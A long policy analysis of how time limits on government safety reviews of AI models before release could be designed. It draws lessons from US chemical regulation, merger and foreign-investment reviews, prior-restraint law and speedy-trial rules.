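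A default hold reverses this. The developer has a strong reason to provide good documents and make its experts available, but the reviewer can avoid blame for a dangerous release by never deciding. A large company can afford to wait, but a start-up with one product may run out of money, or accept conditions it thinks are unjustified just to get an answer.

If officials have to go to court by the deadline, they need evidence that will persuade a judge. This protects developers from delays based on vague suspicions, but officials may allow a release when they are worried and can't yet prove anything. A duty to give written reasons takes less work and can accompany either default. It works only if somebody reads the reasons and can overrule the officials, who could otherwise reuse the same paragraph for every model.

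The table applies these rules to the hypothetical model Heron, whose evaluators are still undecided when the 30 days end on 31 March.

| Rule | Heron on 1 April | Who bears the cost of an unfinished review | Reviewer's temptation | Developer's temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default release | On sale | The public | Object on weak evidence | Answer slowly |
| Default hold | Unreleased, with no end date | The developer and its customers | Put off hard decisions | Accept unjustified conditions |
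| Duty to go to court | Unreleased if officials have sued, otherwise on sale | Officials, who need a case ready in time | Let doubtful models go | Keep back evidence a judge could use |
| Duty to give written reasons | Depends on the default that goes with it | Officials, who have to explain themselves | Use standard wording | Argue with the reasons instead of fixing the fault |

### New chemicals before and after 2016

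The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the EPA before making or importing a new chemical. Under the original law, the company could start 90 days later unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and acted against it, as GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) explains. The agency made a formal decision on only about 20% of submissions. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and let them go to market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

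Some of those chemicals were probably harmless. Freedhoff (2026), in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, told senators that EPA staff sometimes took a quick look and felt confident a chemical was safe, but at other times they didn't know enough and the 90 days ran out before they could do anything. Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law as a Senate aide and later ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. Her testimony gives no figures for how often each case occurred, so it doesn't show how many unsafe chemicals got through.

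Since 2016, companies have had to wait for a positive decision from the EPA. The agency can extend its 90-day review period by up to 90 days for good cause, but by 2023 it had done so only once, after a government shutdown. Between 2017 and 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. According to the National Law Review, it completed 1,163 reviews. Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took at least 181 days, and in May 2022 one in ten of the notices from 2018 was still open. The EPA does not consider itself late, because almost every applicant had agreed to pause the 90-day clock.

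The backlog has barely shrunk since. On 1 July 2025 the EPA had 436 notices under review, although 145 of them were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. In late May 2026 there were about 450. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that some 92% of those were more than 90 days old and 307 had been open for over a year. The council represents manufacturers who want faster reviews, but it takes its numbers from public EPA data. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) gives a total of 571 on 1 June, including applications for exemptions, down from 584 in January. At that pace the EPA would need about 18 years to clear the backlog.

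The new rule rarely stopped a chemical outright. Of the 2,267 notices that EPA had closed by April 2025, it allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions, such as a limit on the amount produced. Companies withdrew 466 notices. The agency blocked only 23 chemicals, and an appeals court later threw out nine of those orders. The hold therefore mainly gave officials time to attach conditions.

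Not everyone agrees that all those conditions were necessary. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition, complained that the EPA restricts even biodegradable substances that qualify for its own list of safer ingredients. His employer, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, reported the testimony in *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. The old rule could not have caused this problem on the same scale, because most chemicals never got a formal decision under it.

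Companies also filed fewer notices with the EPA, down from 450 in the 2017 fiscal year to 192 in 2024. More than half of all applications now go through shorter reviews, mainly a 30-day review for chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. Industry representatives told GAO that slow reviews discourage research and keep older, more harmful chemicals in use. An environmental group replied that companies could speed up reviews by sending complete information, and that a law meant to ensure a thorough check should not be judged by speed.

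### Was it the rule or the staff?

The change of default meant that the EPA had to make formal decisions on all submissions instead of 20% of them, which it estimates increased its workload about fivefold. Funding for the programme stayed roughly level for the next six years. Congress may not have expected the extra work. Freedhoff recalls that during the negotiations the EPA said the new provisions codified what it already did, and that the agency's own reviewers were shocked when they read the finished law.

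In 2022 the EPA office that reviews chemicals had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and estimated that it needed 374. The new chemicals programme had about half the resources it needed. These are the agency's own estimates, made while it was asking Congress for money. But its yearly figures allow a separate check, because the law did not change after 2016.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Notices closed | Share of closed notices allowed without restrictions |
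|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 16% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 16% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 66% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 55% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 43% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 23% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 14% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 19% |

In 2019 and 2020 the EPA closed 325 more notices than it received, but over the next three years it closed 190 fewer than it received. The default hold can't explain that reversal. In October 2020, at the start of the 2021 fiscal year, a reorganization moved about 15% of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to other work, and by June 2022 the division had only two specialists in human health risks. The staff losses fit the drop in output, but the last column suggests another cause. Officials allowed two-thirds of the chemicals without restrictions in 2019 and one in seven in 2023. They may have become more cautious or cleared the easy cases first, and either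 would slow the later reviews even with the same number of staff.

Late information from companies adds to the delay. The EPA examined 94 cases in which new data had forced it to redo part of its assessment, and found that some had been partly redone several times, which added months. In a follow-up report in January 2025, GAO also recommended better management, including a systematic way for the programme to measure its performance. Hiring would probably shorten the queue, but is unlikely on its own to bring most reviews under 90 days.

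But Freedhoff told the Senate that the part of the office that administers the Act had lost about 40 of its roughly 360 people since the end of the Biden administration. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, whose counts differ from the agency's, found that completed reviews fell from 165 in the 2024 fiscal year to 135 in 2025. The firm was encouraged that 18 decisions on notices filed during 2025 took less than six months on average. That average makes reviews look faster than they are, though, because it covers only notices filed and decided within one fiscal year, which can't have taken longer than 12 months.

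Before 2016, chemicals went on sale if the EPA hadn't finished reviewing them when the time ran out, but since then they have had to wait until it finishes. Too few reviewers would have caused problems under either rule. A government that caps review time for AI but has too few evaluators faces the same choice between letting unexamined models be released and making them wait.

Congress considered changing the chemicals law again this year. A Senate draft would set different review periods for chemicals of different complexity, so that familiar ones could go through faster. Freedhoff couldn't tell from the text whether a chemical could go on sale if the EPA missed the new deadlines, and warned that allowing this would bring back the old law. Bergeson & Campbell found no such route in the draft, apart from a special pathway for limited uses. Two experts on the Act disagreed about the draft's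 most important consequence, which is a good reason for a law to state expressly what happens when a deadline is missed. Congress put off the amendments before the midterm elections and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

### The constitutional limit on licensing speech

In the United States, a film distributor has a constitutional right to a quick answer from officials, but a chemical company does not. US courts are suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone may speak or publish, which lawyers call prior restraints. An official can silence a speaker by never answering as effectively as by refusing permission.

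In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. It held that, within a short, specified period, the censors must either license a film or go to court to stop it, and that they must carry the burden of proof there. The state could keep the film from being shown while the court decided, but only briefly.

In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the city required licences for sexually oriented businesses but set no effective limit on how long officials could take to decide. The lead opinion required a decision within a specified and reasonable time and prompt access to a court, but it did not require the city to start the court case. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for large gatherings in parks. The Court held that the *Freedman* procedures don't apply to rules that are neutral about what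 people say, though such rules still need adequate standards and a chance of judicial review.

How far these cases apply to AI depends first on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because weights are instructions to a machine that nobody uses to express ideas to another person. Text that someone produces with a model is probably protected as that person's own speech. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of these points.

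Critics could answer that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its weights can't be separated from the speech it makes possible. Mark and Scher acknowledge this objection and advise legislators to assume a high level of protection. They recommend clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These safeguards would make it less convenient for the government to restrict dangerous models, which Mark and Scher want it to do.

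The legal standard may also depend on what the review tests. A court might treat a test of whether a model can break into a network like the park permits, because it is mainly about what the model does. A test of whether the model will write instructions for a biological weapon is about particular text. Mark and Scher expect that some rules of this second kind would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional standard to meet, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think national security could meet it, and note that in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court accepted a restriction on helping terrorist groups without proof that an attack on the United States was imminent.

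None of this requires automatic release. A law that set a fixed period and then required officials to go to court would fit *Freedman* more closely than one that released every model automatically. The rule most at risk is a mandatory licence with an open-ended hold, which chemical companies now face. Executive Order 14409 is harder to challenge on these grounds because it disclaims any licence, so a developer would first have to show that officials were operating one in practice.

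### De Mooy's proposal and weights that can't be recalled

De Mooy combines several of these rules: a maximum period, release by default, and only five permitted outcomes, one of which is a time-limited delay for more evidence. Officials would have to give written reasons tied to published standards. The developer would see the evidence, apart from narrow national security redactions, and could appeal to another government authority. Any restriction would have to include a way to get it lifted.

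Much of De Mooy's proposal addresses the faults of the chemicals law. The EPA can leave a notice open for years without issuing a refusal that the company could challenge, whereas De Mooy's reviewers would have to decide by a set date. Default release is also less risky than it sounds, because reviewers can order a limited delay. Heron's evaluators, who saw the attack on the power grid on day 20, could order a three-week delay and explain why, and Heron would go on sale automatically only if they did nothing.

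But De Mooy sets no maximum for the bounded delay and doesn't rule out a second one, so officials could turn a 30-day cap into a series of delays, each with its own memo. A developer might also be free to ignore a bounded delay under the present voluntary scheme because, as she points out, an executive order can't force a company to hand over its model unless Congress has already granted that power.

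The harder case is a model whose developer plans to publish the weights. De Mooy mentions open weights only as one factor in deciding which models to review, and the same default would apply to open-weight models. If Heron were a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's computers, officials could order the developer to switch it off after a default release, but they could not recall published weights once people had copies.

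Several of the five outcomes also become less effective. A condition that Heron must refuse certain requests has little effect once users can retrain it to comply. Limited deployment works only if no approved partner leaks the file. A bounded delay or a restriction still works if officials impose it before publication.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that Heron has a serious danger that a longer review would find and prevent, *H* the harm if it is released with that danger, *d* the extra days needed and *c* the cost of each day's delay. Holding the model is worthwhile if

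*p* × *H* > *c* × *d*

Suppose the evaluators need 20 more days and each day of delay costs $500,000, or $10 million in all. If Heron is hosted and officials can shut it down soon after an attack begins, the harm might be $50 million, so a hold is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 20%. If the weights are public and attacks continue for years, the harm might reach $5 billion, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. These figures are invented, and nobody would know *p* or *H* precisely. If the review would catch only half of such dangers, both thresholds would double. A hosted model could also cause irreversible harm within days, for example by helping someone make a pathogen, in which case its threshold would be close to the one for public weights.

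Default release is safer where the government can act effectively afterwards, but the US record on chemicals is discouraging. A court overturned the asbestos ban that the EPA issued under the 1976 law. Congress later strengthened the agency's powers over chemicals already on the market, but the EPA then missed the deadline for nine of its first ten risk evaluations, by up to seven months. Freedhoff thinks some of the chemicals now in American drinking water got there because nobody had to show they were safe first.

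De Mooy's scheme could handle this by setting separate defaults for hosted access and for publishing the weights. When the period expired, the developer could offer Heron as a hosted service but could not publish the weights until officials decided in writing. To keep that hold from lasting for years, the law could borrow from *Freedman* and give officials a few more weeks either to approve publication or to ask a judge to prevent it. The weights would stay unpublished while the judge decided. If Mark and Scher are right that weights aren't speech, the constitutional objection to a hold is also weakest for publishing weights, which nobody can undo. The developer would still lose something, since researchers and small companies use open models because they can run and modify them without the developer's permission.

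Officials would then have to miss two deadlines before unexamined weights became public. That could still happen in an agency as overloaded as the EPA. Congress would also have to pass a law to create the hold, and the administration's August framework leaves open models out of the review.

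## Where does the time go when the clock can be stopped or restarted?

US merger law sets a short deadline, and if the government takes no action in time, the companies may complete their deal. Yet the major merger investigations that ended in 2025 took about a year on average. The agencies didn't have to miss a deadline for investigations to last that long, because much of the time passed before the official count began or after the companies had promised not to close their deals. In reviews of foreign investment, companies often withdraw a case just before the deadline and refile it, which starts a new count.

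### Agreeing not to close

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and typically wait 30 days before closing. Either the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Justice (DOJ) then examines the deal. Before the Act, companies often merged first, and courts were reluctant to separate them afterwards, even if the merger was illegal. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo.

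Before the 30 days end, the agency can issue a "second request" for documents and data if it wants to investigate further. The companies then can't close the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied. Second requests are rare. The Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* lists 2,006 reported deals in the 2025 fiscal year and 41 second requests, about 2% of eligible deals.

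Those few cases take far longer than two 30-day periods. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026), a law firm's survey of major investigations, found that US investigations averaged 12.3 months in 2025, the longest in the survey's 15 years. The average fell to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), which also covers investigations that ended without a public statement from the agency, puts the average for the same half-year at 9.1 months. Dechert counts from the day the companies announce a deal, so its figures include the time they spend preparing their filing.

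Much of the remaining time goes on answering the second request, which can involve millions of documents. The companies decide when to certify that they have complied, so they partly control when the last 30 days begin. But the agency often wants more than 30 days to read the documents, and it can get more time through a timing agreement. According to Morrison & Foerster, a law firm that advises merging companies, DOJ may agree to search fewer employees' files or question fewer witnesses if the companies promise not to close the deal for a set period after complying. DOJ's standard agreement used to set this period at 90 days, and a July 2026 revision cut it to 60, twice the legal period. The companies also promise that if DOJ sues, they won't close until ten days after the court's final judgment.

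The revised agreement also offers a faster route. The companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the matter, and DOJ then decides within 35 days whether to close the investigation, narrow it or continue it in full. The 35 days begin only when both companies have certified that this first batch is complete, and the agreement sets no deadline for negotiating or producing the batch.

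DOJ softened its terms because many companies had stopped signing. They found the negotiations so burdensome that they complied with the whole second request instead, which left the agency only 30 days to review everything. Few major investigations finished near the legal deadline, but companies could still insist on it, so DOJ had to offer something in return for more time.

Officials' promise to work faster has had mixed results. In 2018, DOJ's antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, set out to cut major reviews from an average of 10.8 months to six, according to Next TV's *DOJ's Delrahim Pledges to Speed Merger Reviews*. But Akin found that reviews kept getting longer, from under eight months before 2015 to more than 12 in 2025. The firm attributes this year's fall to the Trump administration's efforts to speed up reviews and to the end of a backlog. Settlements have also become more common,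 and the sample is only 16 investigations. The 30-day periods stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the rise or the fall.

### The months before the clock starts

The European Commission has 25 working days for the first phase of a merger review, or 35 if the companies offer remedies, such as selling part of the business. The count starts on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification, under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions*. A second, in-depth phase lasts 90 working days. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), remedies can extend this to 105 days, and the Commission and the companies can agree on 20 more. The Commission can also stop the clock with a formal decision requesting missing information, and that pause has no fixed length.

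Thirty-five working days are seven weeks, but in 2025 first-phase cases with remedies took 11.9 months on average. Dechert found that about ten of those months passed before the formal notification. Companies send drafts and answer questions during this period, but the official clock has not yet started.

The two in-depth investigations that ended in 2025 took 15.5 months on average, 8.4 of them before notification and 7.1 in the formal review. Without extensions, the two phases of the formal review last 115 working days, a little over five months. The Commission stopped the clock in both cases and agreed to an extension in one, but pauses, extensions and public holidays together added less than two months. Limiting only the pauses would have left most of the delay in place.

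Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2025) explain that the European Commission moves merger review work into talks before formal notification because the first phase has a fixed length, however complex the case, and it doesn't want to run out of time. Companies have little choice but to cooperate, since an incomplete notification doesn't start the clock. The European Round Table for Industry, a group of heads of large companies, complained that reviews were often too long even in simple cases (ERT, 2021). It wanted the Commission to agree a target timetable at the start of these talks and to avoid unjustified pauses.

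Talks before notification aren't necessarily wasted time. The two first-phase merger cases with remedies that ended in the second quarter of 2026 took about 7.8 months in total. The companies signed their deals in October 2025 and notified the Commission in April, and each formal review then finished in the standard 35 working days. In both cases the companies could solve the problem by selling a single business or plant. Companies with a harder problem may need to withdraw their filing and start again. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023* recorded a return of withdrawn and refiled cases, which raised doubts about whether the first phase was long enough to negotiate remedies. There was only one such case in 2025.

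More time can pass after the decision. The Commission sometimes clears a merger on condition that the companies don't close the deal until it has approved a buyer for the business they must sell. In first-phase cases with this condition between 2019 and 2025, the Commission approved the buyer an average of 5.3 months after clearing the merger. An AI review could have a similar gap if officials cleared a model within 30 days but asked the developer to limit access to selected partners until new safeguards were ready.

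### Withdrawing and filing again

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It has 45 days to review a notice and can then investigate for up to 45 more. It can add 15 days once, in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the President, he has another 15 days to decide. The official process can therefore take up to 120 days.

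CFIUS reported 207 notices and 114 investigations for 2025. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices and later refiled 51 of them. The share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). CFIUS used the official extension much less often, for eight notices in 2025 and two in 2024 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Refiling can add up to 90 days without a finding of extraordinary circumstances, although CFIUS must approve the withdrawal.

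Cases that CFIUS closed in the initial 45-day review took 45.4 days on average. The average can exceed 45 because deadlines that fall on a weekend or holiday move to the next business day. An average so close to the limit means that hardly any case ended early, even though these were the easier deals. Declarations, which are shorter filings with a 30-day limit, took 30.1 days on average. Reviewers may treat a maximum as the normal length, and these figures are stronger evidence of that than the FDA's record.

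Cases that went to investigation took 82.8 days on average, with a median of 91, but the real wait was often longer because CFIUS doesn't count days when the clock was stopped, as Clifford Chance points out. By law, the clock stops when Congress fails to fund the agencies involved. Three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days. If CFIUS had accepted a notice on 15 December 2025 and used its full 90 days, the two lapses in 2026 would have added about 80 days. The case would have ended in early June, after about 170 days, but CFIUS would have counted only 90 in its official statistics.

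CFIUS also counts each refiled notice separately. If a company withdraws its notice after 90 days, refiles and uses another 90, the statistics show two notices within the limit instead of one deal that took at least 180 days.

| Review | Legal limit | Measured length | What the measurement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger with a second request | 30 days, then 30 more after the companies comply | 12.3 months in 2025; 9.9 months in the first half of 2026 | Announcement to the end of the investigation |
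| EU first phase with remedies | 35 working days, about 1.6 months | 11.9 months in 2025; about 7.8 months in the second quarter of 2026 (two cases) | Announcement to decision |
| EU in-depth review | 25 working days, then 90 to 125, plus pauses | 15.5 months in 2025 (two cases) | Announcement to decision |
| CFIUS review and investigation | 90 days, or 105 in extraordinary circumstances | 82.8 days in 2025 | Each notice separately, without stopped days |

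### Why applicants agree to wait

Most companies that withdrew a notice in 2025 had just learned that CFIUS considered their deal a national security risk. They asked for more time to consider CFIUS's conditions, such as keeping certain data in the United States. If they had refused to wait, CFIUS could have referred the deal to the President, who can prohibit it and must announce the decision publicly. Presidents issued nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed between 2016 and 2025, while companies withdrew 536 notices during an investigation.

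The choice is easy to calculate. Let *V* be the value of the deal to the company, *c* the cost of each day's delay and *d* the number of extra days. If waiting raises the chance of approval by *g*, the company should agree when

*g* × *V* > *c* × *d*

A company's consent to a delay is poor evidence that the delay is reasonable. In a hypothetical deal worth $200 million, where each day of delay costs $300,000, 90 more days cost $27 million. Waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of approval by more than 13.5 percentage points. A company that expects a refusal today and a probable approval later will therefore accept 90 days even if the reviewer needs only ten.

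The extra time can help both sides. CFIUS cleared 15 notices in 2025 after agreeing on conditions, and a strict limit might have forced it to refuse some deals it could have made safe. In seven other cases, the companies dropped their deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or proposed some that they wouldn't accept. Its report omits the outcomes of the 51 refiled cases, so outsiders can't tell how many deals the extra time saved. In an AI review, a developer that learns of a serious fault on day 28 might also prefer a few more weeks to a refusal.

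Flexibility also limits long reviews to a small group of difficult cases. Nearly 90% of EU merger cases go through a simplified procedure, and CFIUS clears two-thirds of its cases within the first 30 or 45 days. Unlike a longer tier or an exemption, a flexible clock doesn't require anyone to define the difficult cases in advance, which would be an advantage in AI review too.

But delay can also end a project before the regulator makes a decision. In March 2026, the eye-care company Alcon gave up its $365 million purchase of LENSAR, a maker of lasers for cataract surgery, almost a year after announcing it. Alcon blamed the delay and cost of the FTC's review. McDermott's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot Archives* notes that the FTC appeared ready to sue, so Alcon might have lost the deal anyway.

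AI developers have less time to spare than merging companies. GPT-6 Sol came 75 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second 90-day review could last longer than a model remains its company's best product.

### What a limit has to define

The total time *T* from a developer's first contact with the reviewer to the release of its model has four parts:

*T* = *B* + *C* + *S* + *A*

Here *B* is the time before the official start, *C* is the number of days that count towards the limit, *S* is the number of days when the clock is stopped, and *A* is the time between the decision and the release. If the developer refiles, each round adds its own days. A review cap limits only *C*, and only within one round.

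Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, first approaches the reviewer on 10 January and spends 50 days completing its file. The 30-day review begins on 1 March and, because of a 25-day pause, ends on 25 April. The evaluators are still worried, so the developer withdraws the file, resubmits it the same day and gets an answer on 25 May. The process takes 135 days, but the official record shows two 30-day reviews.

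To make *B* measurable, the law needs a start event that both sides can date. Executive Order 14409 doesn't define one, and a vague definition can lead to litigation. EU countries have 15 working days to ask the Commission to take over certain merger reviews. Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR* describes a July 2025 ruling by the EU's General Court on what starts that period. The court held that a national authority must receive "relevant and sufficient information", so merely informing it about a merger isn't enough. The parties can still argue about what is sufficient. For AI, the period could start on the first day evaluators can run the complete model, which an access log would record.

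A reviewer could still delay the start of the clock by asking for one more document. CFIUS has a separate deadline of ten business days to accept a formal notice or comment on it, and in 2025 it accepted notices after 3.4 business days on average. An AI law could give reviewers five days to list everything missing, and treat the file as complete if they didn't.

To limit *S*, the law needs a closed list of reasons for stopping the clock, as US law has for criminal trials. The list could include missing information that only the developer holds and a fault in the evaluators' access, with each pause ending when the problem is resolved. It could also allow a pause by agreement if the law limits its length, as the EU does with its 20 extra working days. When a developer refiles a model, the days already used should still count, because otherwise refiling could extend the review without limit.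 The count should restart only if the developer has substantially repaired the model, because evaluators then have to repeat their tests.

Outsiders also need the total time for each model, including reviews that are still open. DOJ promised in 2018 to publish statistics on the length of its merger reviews, but law firms still piece together much of this information from companies' disclosures to investors. Akin found that the two US agencies had issued press releases on the outcomes of only 14 of the 41 second requests from the 2025 fiscal year. Researchers may not have even this much information about AI models, because developers can keep a US review secret. The reviewer would have to publish the dates of first contact, official start, every pause, decision and release, and link all the filings for the same model, which would give a total of 135 days for Heron.

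## What happened when trial deadlines made room for complex cases?

Criminal courts have had to fit complicated cases into fixed time limits for decades. In 1974 the US Congress set a short limit for federal trials and let judges extend it case by case. Canada's Supreme Court set a much longer limit in 2016 and allowed few exceptions. American judges and lawyers have learned to work around their limit. Canada's limit is harder to avoid, but it has ended prosecutions for serious crimes. In 2026 the Court and Parliament both made it more flexible.

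### Seventy days that can last for years

Under the US Speedy Trial Act, federal prosecutors have 30 days after an arrest to file a formal charge. The trial must begin within 70 days of that filing or of the defendant's first appearance in the trial court, whichever is later. The Act also gives the defence at least 30 days to prepare before the trial starts.

The 70-day clock stops often. A pretrial motion, a request for the judge to decide something before the trial, stops it from the day of filing, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011) notes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Speedy Trial Act 1974*, part of a manual for prosecutors, also lists the absence of the defendant or an essential witness, appeals on preliminary questions, and delays caused by a co-defendant, so one person's motion can stop the clock for everyone being tried together.

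Most of these events have dates that both sides can check, but the last item on the list depends on a judge's judgment. A judge may postpone the trial, and exclude the whole postponement from the count, after finding that the "ends of justice" outweigh the interest of the public and the defendant in a speedy trial. The judge must put the reasons on the record. One factor in the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Speedy Trial* (2024), is whether the case is "so unusual or so complex" that the parties can't reasonably prepare in time. A case can qualify because of the number of defendants, the nature of the prosecution or a new legal question. Congress set no maximum for the length or number of these postponements.

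The Speedy Trial Act bars judges from postponing a trial because the court's calendar is generally congested or because the prosecutor failed to prepare diligently. The EPA could let its chemical reviews run late for years while it was short of staff, but a federal court that is short of judges is still supposed to meet the 70-day deadline. In practice, a busy judge may welcome a request for more time because a case is complex, and the ban on citing congestion doesn't prevent the judge from granting it.

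Suppose four people are charged with fraud and their trial begins 1,000 days later. Motions stop the clock for 200 days. The judge also grants three postponements of 250 days each because the lawyers have millions of documents to read. Only the remaining 50 days count toward the deadline, so the trial meets it with 20 days left.

The seriousness of the crime matters only if the trial is late and the defendant asks for dismissal before it begins; it doesn't lengthen the limit. The judge must then dismiss the charges but decides whether prosecutors may refile them, based on how serious the offence is, what led to the dismissal, and how a new prosecution would affect the Act and the administration of justice. If prosecutors refile, they get a new 70 days, much as companies get a new count when they refile a notice with CFIUS. A missed deadline therefore tends to set prosecutors back less when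 the charge is serious.

### Who wants a fast trial?

A time limit needs somebody who benefits from enforcing it. Hopwood (2014), in *The Not So Speedy Trial Act*, argues that nobody in American criminal courts does. Prosecutors and defence lawyers both rely on delay and routinely ask for postponements. Overburdened trial judges, who had opposed the Speedy Trial Act from the start, don't enforce it as written. Appeal judges would rather weaken its requirements than overturn an otherwise sound conviction.

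According to the Department of Justice's manual, defendants may not expressly waive their rights under the Act. The public also has an interest in prompt trials, so the decision isn't the defendant's alone. But a defence lawyer can get nearly the same result by asking for a postponement on the ground of complexity, and if the prosecutor agrees, nobody in the courtroom has a reason to object. Merging companies also agree to delays when they sign timing agreements with the Department of Justice, but usually because the government might sue them, whereas the defence in a criminal case often wants the extra time as much as the government does.

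Hopwood credits the Act with reducing delays before trial at first, and attributes their later increase to the courts' failure to enforce it. The incentives make that explanation plausible, but the increase alone doesn't prove it. Cases may also have become harder to prepare as investigators collected more electronic evidence, which would justify some of the postponements. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how long similar cases took before and after judges began granting postponements more freely, and how much of each postponement the lawyers spent working on the case.

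Hopwood proposes that prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges follow the Act as written. He doesn't want Congress to rewrite it. If he is right about their incentives, this would be difficult, because each would have to give up something they find useful.

### Canada's 18 and 30 months

Canada's constitution gives accused people the right to a trial "within a reasonable time" but doesn't specify a number of days. Judges used to decide after the fact whether a delay was reasonable, by examining its causes and the harm to the accused. In *R. v. Jordan* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada replaced this method with two ceilings on delay.

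Barrett Jordan was charged in December 2008 over a telephone drug-dealing operation, and his trial ended 49 and a half months later. He was responsible for five and a half of those months, mostly because he changed lawyers shortly before the trial. Two lower courts had accepted the remaining 44 months as reasonable for a case of modest complexity. All nine Supreme Court judges disagreed and ended the prosecution, although crowded courts had caused part of the delay.

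Five of the nine also agreed on a new rule that a trial in provincial court must end within 18 months of the charge. The limit is 30 months in a superior court, which usually hears the more serious cases, or in provincial court after a preliminary inquiry. Delay beyond the limit is presumed unreasonable, and the prosecution has to justify it. If it can't, the judge orders a stay of proceedings, which ends the case without a verdict.

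Canada counts much of the time that the United States excludes. Judges subtract delay that the defence waives or causes on its own, for example with a frivolous application. They don't subtract time for ordinary, legitimate applications, because the Court allowed for that work when it chose the ceilings. They also don't subtract days when the defence was unavailable if the court or the prosecutor was unavailable too. This makes routine steps simpler to handle than in the United States, because nobody has to litigate which ones to exclude, but it requires a higher limit.

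The count can stop before the verdict. In the 2020 case *K.G.K.*, a man charged with sexual offences against his stepdaughter asked for a stay 43 months after the charge. The evidence and arguments had ended about nine months earlier, and the judge was still deliberating. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *To be tried within a reasonable time* (2020) explains that the Supreme Court excluded this deliberation time from the ceilings. As in merger reviews, the wait can continue for months after the official count has stopped.

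### When is a case complex enough?

The prosecution can justify a trial that exceeds the ceiling only by proving exceptional circumstances, which are mainly of two kinds. The first is a particular event, such as an illness, an extradition or a witness who unexpectedly changes their story. The judge subtracts the delay it causes, except for any part that the prosecution or the courts could reasonably have avoided. The second is a case that is particularly complex as a whole.

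Complexity can come from the evidence or from the legal issues. According to the Court, signs of complexity include a large volume of documents, many witnesses, demanding expert evidence, charges that cover a long period, many pretrial applications and several people on trial together. Prosecutors create some of this complexity by deciding how many charges to bring and whom to try together. They therefore also have to show that they made and followed a concrete plan to limit the delay, though the plan need not have succeeded.

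A serious charge isn't enough to qualify a case as complex. The Court noted that a typical murder trial usually won't qualify, while terrorism or organized crime cases often will, because of the evidence and issues they involve. Prosecutors know how serious a charge is when they bring it, so they can give the case priority from the start. Seriousness is also a poor guide to how much work a case needs, since a killing in front of three witnesses may take less court time than a tax fraud with 40 shell companies.

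People accused of serious crimes also have a lot to lose from a long wait, which they often spend in jail. But victims and the public have a strong interest in a verdict, and a stay prevents one. The Court applied the rule in a companion case, *R. v. Williamson*, which concerned old sexual offences against a minor and had taken 35 months. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC establishes new framework assessing delay* reports that the judges split six to three over the weight of society's interest in a trial. The majority upheld the stay.

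The prosecution also can't argue that the delay did the accused no harm, or blame chronic delays in the court system, a restriction similar to the American ban on citing congestion. The exception is therefore narrow, but it has no time limit. If a judge finds that complexity justifies the time a case took, the delay is reasonable and the prosecution continues, however far it ran past the deadline.

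### The case against a number

Four judges, led by Thomas Cromwell, agreed that Jordan's trial had taken too long but rejected the ceilings. They would have kept asking how long each kind of case should take, and allowed some further delay when the public interest in a trial was exceptionally strong. A serious charge could have helped justify that delay, but it didn't save the prosecution of Jordan.

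They argued that a reasonable time can't be reduced to a number, and that if the country wanted one, Parliament rather than a court should choose it. They also criticized how the majority had arrived at 18 and 30 months. The older guidelines had allowed eight to ten months of waiting for a provincial court to become available, so the 18-month ceiling left another eight to ten months for the work on the case itself. In a case with a preliminary inquiry and a trial, the guidelines had allowed 14 to 18 months of waiting, so the 30-month ceiling left 12 to 16 for the work. Cromwell found it illogical to give generally much more complex cases so little extra time. The Court had heard no evidence or argument about the effect of these ceilings, so they have about as little basis as the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

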